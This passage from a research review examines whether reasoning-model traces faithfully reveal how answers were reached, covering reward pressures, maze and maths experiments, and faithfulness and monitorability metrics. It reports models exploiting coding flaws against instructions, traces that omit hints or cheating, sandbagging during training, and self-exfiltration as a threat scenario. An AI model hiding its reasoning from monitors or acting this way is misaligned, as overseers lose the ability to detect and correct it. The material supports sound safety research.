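The language reward gives the model no direct incentive to hide what it did. "The note says £52, so I'll go with that" is entirely in English, so it earns the full language reward, and deleting it gains the model nothing. The reward could still make the trace less revealing indirectly, if a model that reasons better in a mixture of languages responds by doing more of its reasoning inside the network and less in the trace. DeepSeek-AI's experiment with the language reward measured consistency and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether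 the traces became more or less candid.

Other rewards for good reasoning can act like penalties, though less obviously. A grader that checks whether each step is valid would mark down the sentence about the note, since copying a number is not a valid step in the calculation. The model could then score higher by inventing a booking fee. A grader that scores how convincing the trace is would create the same incentive. Rewards for brevity also favour leaving the sentence out, though only slightly, and Baker and colleagues worry that they could move reasoning out of the text altogether. Developers can check each reward by asking whether an honest admission would lower it, and they could even reward the admission.

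Supervised fine-tuning works differently because it trains the model to imitate examples and never scores the model's own behavior, so the model has no penalty to avoid by hiding cheating. But it can learn from the examples what to include in a trace and what to leave out. If every example calculates the total neatly from the prices and none mentions a stray note, the model may keep writing neat calculations even when a note determined its answer. R1's cold-start examples were at some risk of this because annotators had rewritten them to read naturally, and rewriting can easily remove an awkward admission.

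Baker and colleagues say the effect of supervised fine-tuning on monitorability is unclear. They say it could introduce less monitorable traces that reinforcement learning then strengthens. A reader commenting below Redwood Research's review suggests that examples could teach a model that its reasoning ought to look nice, whoever wrote them, but guesses that this matters little if the model imitates them before reinforcement learning. These are conjectures, and the penalty experiments can't show which is right.

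Even when the reward ignores the trace, another standard part of reinforcement learning may put pressure on it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on coding tasks with known flaws and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway. In one run with a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to a reference copy of itself, as in GRPO, the model's traces did not match what it did. In a run without the penalty, they did match. One possible explanation is that a well-behaved starting model would seldom write about cheating, so the penalty discourages such sentences wherever they appear. Two runs are too few to establish that the penalty caused the difference, but R1-Zero's training also had a KL penalty, though a very weak one.

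Those who argue against shaping traces allow for exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training traces to "look nice", all else being equal, but accepts that process supervision may be worth some loss of monitorability. Korbak and colleagues say the same could be true of a method that greatly improved a model's behaviour and only slightly reduced monitorability. Both decline to recommend that developers publish raw traces, because publication would create pressure to clean them up.

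Baker and colleagues suggest having a separate model summarise the trace, which would give users readable text without changing the trace itself. Users would read the summary and monitors would read the original. The decoupled prover-verifier game divides the work in much the same way. This arrangement would make most rewards for readability unnecessary, but users would have to rely on the summary being accurate and the trace being a faithful record of the model's reasoning, and they could check neither.

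## The case that traces explain little under either kind of training

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubts that a trace can show how a model reached its answer, even with good training. Both sides of the dispute over guidance assume that it can. The group accepts that writing a trace helps a model find correct answers, but argues that what the words mean to a person may play no part in how they help. If so, anyone who asks which kind of training makes traces more interpretable is mistaking the words' readable meaning, a by-product, for an explanation of the answer.

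Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues set out this position in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They point out that a model trained on human text will write "hmm", "wait" and "aha" much as people do. DeepSeek-AI highlighted an "aha moment" in its model's traces. A person's "aha" usually marks a change in their thinking, but Kambhampati's group argues that when a model writes it, the next step of computation differs from the last only in having one more token in its input. *State over Tokens* (2025) draws a related distinction between reasoning text, which is the trace read as English, and reasoning tokens, which are the same symbols viewed as carrying a computation's state from one step to the next. The tokens could carry that state well even if the text were false.

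The group sees the history of DeepSeek-R1 as support for this view. The cold start on curated traces lowered accuracy, and nobody measured whether the steps in the new traces were more correct. The point about measurement is fair, though later training recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Kambhampati and colleagues call it accidental when a trace reads as sound reasoning. They expect such readability to decline as developers do more training on answers alone, and they wouldn't try to preserve it. They think a persuasive trace can do harm, and cite an experiment by their own group in which people saw answers they couldn't check. People were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they also saw the trace or a summary of it. Kambhampati and colleagues advise checking the answer itself and ignoring the trace.

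They test whether a trace's steps follow from the question and lead logically to the answer, a property called validity. Validity differs from reliance and disclosure. The face-mask solution, for instance, was invalid but may still have been faithful.

### Mazes with mismatched traces

Checking validity is hard when the trace is pages of loose English, so the group turned to a task with exact rules. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The example traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly takes the one with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance left. It marks that cell as closed and adds its free neighbours to the list. The trace logs these operations, so a program can replay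 it and check whether each one was legal.

In the main experiment, the team shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original one. One training set used loop-free mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, and the other used grids with randomly placed walls. Each set had 500,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of test mazes that each model solved.

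| Test mazes | Wilson training, no traces | Wilson training, correct traces | Wilson training, swapped traces | Scattered-wall training, correct traces | Scattered-wall training, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk (cave-like) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
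| Scattered walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid trace, yet they matched or beat the others in almost every comparison. When the team swapped only some of the logs, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the training examples need to be consistent but not meaningful.

They speculate that a trace works as a prompt augmentation, meaning extra text that makes a correct answer more likely. If *T* is the question and *A* the added text, *A* is useful whenever P(correct | *T* + *A*) is greater than P(correct | *T*). *A* can meet that condition without making sense to a person. They compare the trace to the strings of gibberish that can get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse.

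The result may arise because the answer to a maze is a long list of moves, which lets a model work through the maze while writing the answer. A model trained from scratch also learns from the swapped logs which coordinates are neighbours, even though the logs are useless for the maze in question, so they may have helped during training without helping the models solve any particular maze. If so, the result would still be a warning against reading the trace as an explanation, but it would be little evidence about tasks for which the model needs a trace.

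Even training on correct examples did not guarantee valid traces. On Wilson mazes, the model trained on correct logs produced a valid trace for 97.7% of its correct answers. In a smaller run, that share fell from 88% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 52% on the hardest. The standard is strict, since one illegal operation in a log of thousands of tokens makes the trace invalid.

After this supervised training, the team added a stage of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for R1-Zero. Of the two models trained on correct logs, the Wilson model's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its traces stayed about as valid as before. The scattered-wall model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the valid share of its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Per 100 mazes, its correct answers with a valid trace fell from about 46 to 39, while those with an invalid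 trace rose from about 11 to 50. The two models trained on swapped logs reached close to 100% accuracy on their own kinds of maze without producing a single valid trace. So rewarding answers can make traces less meaningful, though it doesn't always, and it didn't make the swapped-log models' traces meaningful.

### Traces for models and traces for people

The group's other experiments used pretrained models and ordinary English. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about which events in a list overlapped in time. They compared four kinds of example trace: DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of them, explanations another model wrote from them, and short correct traces produced by a program. The program's traces only named the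 type of time relation and quoted the relevant fact.

R1's traces gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B, and the program's correct traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. The team then had 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, each rate five examples on a five-point scale. R1's traces scored about 3.4 for how well people could follow them, predict the next step and understand the model's conclusion, while the program's scored between 4.6 and 4.9. People rated the mental demand of reading R1's traces at 4.65 and that of the program's at 2.31.

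R1's low score suggests that its developers had limited success in making its traces readable. However, the study didn't include R1-Zero's traces, so it can't show whether guidance made R1's any better. The ratings also don't measure faithfulness in the sense used here. The faithfulness questions asked whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the facts supplied, which a person can judge without knowing anything about the model. The four kinds of trace also differed in length, content and clarity. R1's long traces may have taught the models more because they contained more reasoning, and people may have disliked them for their length.

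A companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, better isolates the effect of trace correctness. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained one copy of each model on the program's short traces and another on traces of the same form with the wrong question type and the wrong fact, followed by the right answer. They trained a third copy on answers alone. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on the time questions (CoTemp), on real search queries (MARCO) and on simple reasoning exercises (bAbI).

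| Model and test | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably lead to correct answers, and these results support that. But incorrect traces did better than correct ones in only three of the seven comparisons, and did worse with the largest model. The results without traces are more informative. In six of the seven comparisons, training on answers alone gave the best result or came within four percentage points of it. The models mostly didn't need a trace for these questions, which helps explain why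 the content of the trace mattered little. Traces made a large difference only for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct ones worked better but incorrect ones also helped a great deal.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports a milder version of the same finding. Fine-tuning on model-written traces that end in the wrong answer can improve reasoning more than fine-tuning on human-written ones, though the model-written traces may still contain many good steps. These studies show that a developer can't make a trace meaningful just by supplying examples, and that the examples that improve accuracy most aren't necessarily the ones people find clearest. They don't show that reward-only training produces more interpretable traces.

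### One account of many computations

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion based on how models compute. They were worried by how often researchers take traces at face value. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model.

Under their standard, a trace is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps disclose all the relevant causes. The soundness requirement goes beyond reliance and disclosure, and the face-mask solution would fail on that requirement alone. Some of the disagreement about whether traces are faithful is therefore about what "faithful" means.

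Barez and colleagues argue that the Transformer architecture makes the standard hard to meet. A trace gives one step after another, but a network does many things at once. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall the fact, calculate it and match it to similar problems. A written account can describe only one of these routes, and if someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12", another route may still produce 12. This would apply to both kinds of training, since neither changes the architecture. However, Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning models mention hints more often than ordinary chat models do, so training must make some difference.

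One of their examples is a trace that gives a triangle's longest side as 16 and later, without comment, uses the correct value of 13, which the written calculation did not produce. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through features that act like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school. It gave that explanation after the answer, so the example is weaker evidence about traces, which come before the answer.

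Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of the case against traces comes from treating an incomplete account as a false one. Many of the studies that Barez and colleagues rely on add a hint to the question and count the trace as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava asked whether such a trace still helps to produce the answer.

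Their method, causal mediation analysis, can be illustrated with the ticket problem. The model writes one trace for the plain question and another for the question with the stray note giving £52. The researcher then puts the second trace after the plain question and measures how much more probable £52 becomes. Because the plain question has no note, any rise must come through the trace. Adding the note while keeping the first trace measures the note's direct effect, which bypasses the trace. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, the effect through the trace was above zero for all three models and all three sets of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. In several cases it was at least as large as the direct effect.

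These traces therefore played some part in producing the answer. But a reader would still not have learned about the professor, which is what Barez and colleagues warn about. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled sixteen traces from one of the models, Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single traces leave things out for lack of space. But a user who sees only one trace may still not learn about the professor, and hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares rarely came up however many traces they sampled. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

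### Tasks that require writing

A model can often calculate square roots, do short sums and answer questions about a list of dates without writing a trace. The main reply to the sceptics is that if a harder task can't be solved without using the trace as working memory, the trace must contain some of the work.

Korbak and colleagues also expect that, by default, people can understand the reasoning that a hard task forces a model to write in its trace, because pretraining gives models a strong habit of using words as people do. They think this matters most for the gravest risks. A model that tried to copy itself out of a company's servers unnoticed would probably have to plan at length, and the plan would have to appear somewhere in its text. They acknowledge that some harmful acts need little reasoning, and that the number of such acts will grow as models learn to do more without writing.

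Some of the best evidence for the reply comes from a paper that Kambhampati himself co-wrote. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swapping experiment with computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each problem lists facts, such as how many manatees live in each salt marsh, and asks for a quantity that depends on a chain of them. Some of the facts are irrelevant. The answer is a single number from 0 to 22, so a model can't work through the problem while writing the answer, as it could with a maze path. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

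| Traces in training | Average up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

The 81.7% average for swapped traces comes from short problems, and the model that wrote no trace did better, so the similarity to the maze result is misleading. At 15 operations, the model with swapped traces was barely above guessing, while the model with correct traces was nearly perfect. When problems were too long to solve without writing, the model needed a trace that was about the problem.

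The trace did not have to be readable to help. In the jumbled versions, the team put the tokens of each example's opening sentences in random order and left the rest intact. The models learned to write a garbled block of names and numbers followed by clear sentences. With 10% of the sentences jumbled, accuracy was as good as with correct traces. With 30% jumbled, the model still solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the one without a trace. The jumbled text still contained all the names and values, which was apparently enough to make it useful. This supports the argument that hard tasks force models to put their working in the trace, but not the hope that people will be able to follow it, at least for models without the habit from pretraining that Korbak and colleagues describe.

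Traces could be invalid even when the model needed them to reach the answer. For the model trained only on correct traces, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. About half of those invalid traces had no grammar or arithmetic errors, so a reader would have found the mistake only by comparing each step with the problem. Some of the mistakes may be harmless, because the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if it has the same value as the right one.

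The team also tested whether models trained on these problems calculate only what the question requires, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. At 15 operations, 99.9% of the model's traces had no unnecessary calculations when the examples had none, compared with 40% when the examples calculated everything. A developer who guides a model towards concise traces may get them without the planning they seem to imply.

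Findings from puzzle models may not carry over to large ones, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly. Their models and the maze models learned every symbol from the puzzles alone, so training on swapped traces could leave those symbols without meaning. A large model has already been trained on many sentences like "half of £14 is £7" before it is trained to reason, so it would have to unlearn a lot to use those words for something else. Developers also don't deliberately pair each question with another question's trace. Rewarding a model for solving hard problems favours traces that help it solve them, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy the examples whether or not they help.

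Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on the mazes and report largely consistent results. Pretraining was not enough to tie performance to the meaning of the trace, at least on a task where the model can do some of the working in the answer itself. Puduppully and colleagues add that their problems were about as favourable to valid traces as possible, with perfect examples, a fixed format and no reason for the model to hide anything. This makes the invalid traces harder to dismiss.

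The argument from necessity therefore supports the claim that models rely on their traces for hard tasks, under either kind of training, but it gives much less support to claims about disclosure. It also depends on knowing which tasks are hard for a given model. Those tasks change as models get better at solving problems without writing, so researchers have to test for them, for example by cutting a trace short and seeing whether the answer changes.

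## How the faithfulness of a trace is tested

Cutting a trace short is one of several tests in which researchers change something and see what happens to the answer. Each test can rule out at most one way a trace might mislead, so a model can pass one and fail another.

### Editing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the edits that most later work builds on. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces averaged only four sentences.

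The first test cuts each trace short after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same as with the full trace, the missing sentences made no difference. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

In the second test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the trace and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. They changed the 24% to 20% in the trace. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so it was clearly using the trace. Across the eight sets of questions, this test gave nearly the same ranking as the first.

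The model's reliance on a trace depended little on whether the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the model relied on them more than it did on any other question set except AQuA.

An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to reach it another way, as in Barez and colleagues' square-root example. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, while unfaithful traces were more common where its belief was weak. Inserting mistakes is also a less reliable test for reasoning models, because they often check their work. If the model writes "wait, that should be 24%" and corrects the mistake, its answer doesn't change, even though it has read the trace closely.

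Two more edits test whether a trace improves accuracy through something other than the meaning of its text. A model might encode hidden information in its choice of words, so Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the start of each trace without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the original wording carried no hidden information. The trace might also help by giving the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced the trace with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. But the model had probably seen little text like that in training, so it may not have learned to use the dots.

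The team also found that, on seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model could answer more of the questions without writing one. A reliance score therefore depends on how hard the questions are for the model, so two training methods can get different scores just because they produce models of different ability.

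### Measuring reliance with probabilities

Counting changed answers misses changes in confidence. If the probability of £49 rises from 60% to 95% over a trace, the answer stays the same even though the trace had an effect. Yu and colleagues measure such changes with a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR).

They cut the trace after each token and record the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave. Call this *p*ₖ after the first *k* tokens and *q* after the whole trace of *T* tokens. The score is the average difference between the two:

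CIR = (1/*T*) × the sum of JS(*p*ₖ, *q*) for *k* = 1 to *T*

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the model's answer and anything else. If *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then

JS(*p*, *q*) = H(*m*) − ½[H(*p*) + H(*q*)], where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

H is the entropy. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty, and the divergence ranges from 0 to 1.

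Here is the calculation for the ticket problem with invented probabilities, cutting after each sentence instead of each token.

| Last sentence kept | Probability of £49 | Divergence from the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| A child pays £7. | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Three children pay £21. | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Two adults pay £28. | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| The total is £49. | 0.90 | 0.00 |

In the first row, *m* is 0.5, so H(*m*) is 1. H(0.1) and H(0.9) are both 0.47, so the divergence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The average of the four divergences is 0.27. For the model that copied £52 from a stray note, suppose the probability of £52 is 0.88 after the first sentence and 0.90 after each of the others. The score is then below 0.001, because the model's answer was already set before it wrote the calculation.

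A score near zero is good evidence that the model would have given the same answer without most of the trace. A high score shows that the text affected the answer, but it may still not explain the answer accurately or readably. The partly jumbled traces that helped Puduppully and colleagues' small models would probably get high scores, for example.

The score also depends on when the model settles on its answer. If the trace above went on for four more sentences of checking, with the probability steady at 0.90, the score would halve to 0.13, even though the answer would depend on the calculation just as much as before. This could matter when comparing a model that writes brief solutions with one like DeepSeek-R1, which often returns to questions it has already answered.

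### Removing one step at a time

Cutting a trace short removes everything after a certain point, so it can't show which sentences mattered. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) instead delete one sentence at a time and keep the rest. They define necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also give the model each sentence by itself, and define sufficiency as the share that produce the original answer. This sufficiency measures whether single sentences are enough for the model, not whether the whole trace is enough for an outside reader. Their score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), which is high when the answer depends on many of the sentences and few are enough on their own.

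One of their examples is the film review "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps before calling it negative. Removing any one step didn't change the answer, and any one step alone was enough to produce it, so the score is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps, with a necessity of 44% and a sufficiency of 67%, so its score is 0.44 × (1 − 0.67), or about 0.15.

Low necessity can mean that the model ignores its steps or that its steps repeat information. If someone deletes "Three children pay £21" from the ticket trace, the last sentence still gives the total. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open model, answered 2% of school mathematics problems correctly without writing any steps and 96% with them, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of the trace helps while the particular steps do not matter, but repetition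 among the steps would explain the results equally well.

Some of the high scores are also doubtful. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on film reviews, with a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. The reviews have two possible labels, so a model shown a single sentence and guessing at random would match its original answer about half the time. The 1.6% rate suggests that o4-mini often gave no usable answer to the edited prompts, which would have inflated its necessity too.

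Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning for the high scores of o4-mini and two DeepSeek-R1 models. But the two DeepSeek-R1 models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the same sizes as distilled models that DeepSeek-AI trained by supervised fine-tuning on R1's traces. If they are those distilled models, their scores can't be evidence for reward-only training.

### Sufficiency for an outside reader

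A trace may affect the model's answer but be too vague for anyone else to follow. Yu and colleagues test for this with a second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning. They first delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace. A separate model, the verifier, then follows the trace twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the average over many traces.

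With its total removed, the tidy ticket solution still gives £21 for the children and £28 for the adults. A verifier can add these to get £49 without the question, so the trace scores 1. The trace "Find the child fare, multiply, add the adults" contains no prices. The verifier might work out £49 if it also had the question, but without it the verifier can only report that it found no answer, so the trace scores 0.

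The verifier's two answers only have to agree with each other. If the trace mistakenly gives £24 for the children, the verifier reaches £52 both times, and the trace scores 1 even though the answer is wrong. The trace would also score 1 if it pointed clearly to £49 but the model answered something else, because the formula leaves out the model's own answer. A high score therefore means that the trace is explicit, whether or not it is correct or influenced the model's answer.

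Yu and colleagues called the score permissive and placed more weight on low values. They worried that a model trained to score well could copy the question into its trace, so in a stricter version they removed any restatement of the question before the verifier read the trace. Replacing the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4.1-mini barely changed the results. They used both of their scores to test whether starting from worked examples makes models rely more on their traces.

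### Hint tests

To test whether a trace discloses what influenced an answer, researchers usually introduce a known influence and check whether the trace mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example through slanted worked examples. The models chose that answer more often, but gave other reasons for it in their traces.

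Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and used it to follow models through reinforcement learning. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours D. If the model switches to D, the researcher assumes the hint caused the switch, and a judge checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. If 40 answers in 100 switch and 16 of those 40 traces acknowledge the hint, the disclosure rate is 16/40, or 40%.

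Some of those switches may be chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) corrects for this by asking each question many times with and without the hint. In its example, a model without the hint guesses evenly among four options, so it picks D, the hinted answer, 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85). The hint's total effect is the difference, 0.60.

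Out of 100 answers with the hint, 85 are D, and the hint must have caused at least 60 of them. The hint actually caused 80, but a researcher can't tell that from the answers alone. Guan and colleagues therefore give a judge the full score of 1 for finding the hint's influence in 60 or more of the 85 traces. A judge who finds it in 45 scores 45/60, or 0.75. The correction is lenient, since in this example 20 of the 80 traces the hint influenced could show no sign of it without lowering the score.

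With small samples, a hint that does nothing will still appear to have a positive effect on about half the questions by chance, and the judge will then search those traces for an influence that wasn't there. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) addresses this by taking 30 answers with the hint and 30 without. It uses 60% of each set to decide whether the effect is clearly larger than chance would produce, and calculates the score from the rest.

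The remedy changed one of their own results. They had repeatedly tested a frontier model for sandbagging, or deliberately answering badly, during reinforcement learning. Late in the run, the model mostly stopped sandbagging, and many of its remaining wrong answers were just mistakes, which made its traces seem less monitorable. With the new filter, too few questions qualified after step 600 to report a score. A comparison between guided and reward-only models could go wrong in the same way if one follows hints less often. Researchers also set different thresholds for how much a hint must change the outputs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), for example, counts only cases in which the hint changes at least 5% of them.

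A trace that omits a hint that changed the answer is incomplete, but it may still have helped produce the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava found with mediation analysis. A trace that mentions the hint may still misdescribe how it was used. A model that mentioned every cue in every prompt would get a perfect disclosure rate, but its traces wouldn't show which cues mattered, so *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also accounts for false positives.

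### Paired questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for undisclosed influences using plain factual questions without added hints. They asked separately whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, so one answer should be yes and the other no.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked instead whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those traces included the argument that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, and a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing them.

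The team wrote 4,834 such pairs, collected ten answers to each question, and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. Suppose a model correctly answers yes to the first question nine times in ten, but correctly answers no to the second only twice. The gap in accuracy is 70 percentage points, above the required 50, so the pair meets the first condition. Second, the model must lean towards yes or no by at least five points across all similar questions, for example by answering yes 56% of the time. Third, the model must do worse on the question where this lean leads to the wrong answer, which here is the second question.

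| Model | Flagged pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low rate with thinking was measured with a limit of 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 64,000, the rate rose slightly, partly because the model invented reasons for an answer where it had said, at the lower limit, that it lacked the information.

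Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models often lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it. As evidence, they found that a model's internal activations partly encode this leaning before the trace begins. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls, in which case the trace could accurately describe faulty recall. The results were fairly stable. When the team collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

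The test catches one kind of failure well, and it needs no planted hint. It can't detect an unfaithful trace behind a correct answer, because a model that gets both questions right passes however it reached its answers. R1's low rate therefore doesn't show that its traces usually disclose what influenced them.

### Scoring a reader of the trace

Researchers use hint tests and paired questions to look for what a trace leaves out. Safety work may only need monitorability, meaning that a monitor can detect the behavior of interest from the trace. Guan and colleagues measure this with a score called g-mean², the monitor's true positive rate times its true negative rate.

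Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 coding tasks. A monitor that reads the traces flags 18 of those 20, but also flags 4 of the 80 tasks where the model didn't cheat. Its true positive rate is 0.90 and its true negative rate is 0.95, so its g-mean², the product of the two, is about 0.86. A monitor that flags every task has a true negative rate of zero and scores 0, while one that flags half the tasks at random scores about 0.25.

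The team chose g-mean² over F1, a common score that combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. F1 depends on how often the model cheats, unlike the two rates in g-mean². If the model cheated on 90 tasks out of 100, a monitor that flagged every trace would have an F1 of 0.95. Training can change how often a model cheats, so a change in F1 during training might not reflect any change in the traces.

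To calculate the score, the team needs to know what the model actually did, which they determine in three ways. One is the hint test, with the corrected rate as the true positive rate. Another uses problems with only a few known solutions. For instance, a physicist can find a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels by using time dilation or one of two related methods. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor looks for that method in the trace. The team sets the true negative rate to 1 for these problems because a model can choose the right method and still make an arithmetic mistake, which leaves no fair way to define a true negative.

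The third approach uses tasks where the outcome shows whether the model cheated. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated. But if the task is possible after all, an honest solution is labeled as cheating, and a monitor that correctly clears it is scored as wrong.

A g-mean² score depends on both the trace and the monitor reading it, so a better monitor can raise the score without any change in the model. A high score also doesn't require a complete trace. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model doing a long multiplication omits the step 2 × 2 = 4, which any reader who knows that fact can fill in.

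### Measuring readability

The simplest way to measure readability is to ask people, as Bhambri and colleagues did with their five-point scales. This is slow and expensive for long traces, so developers increasingly use a model instead. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) published a prompt for this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Any capable model can use it to rate a trace for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They tested the ratings by deliberately damaging traces. A strong model may still follow text that a person could not, and neither rating shows whether the model that wrote the trace used that reasoning to reach its output.

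In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured legibility with a task instead of opinions. They gave a much weaker model the opening part of a strong model's trace and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer openings, using only traces that had led to correct answers. The main score is the weak model's average accuracy over all the openings. For example, if it solves 20% of problems with a quarter of the trace, 30% with half, 60% with three-quarters and 90% with all of it, the score is 50%.

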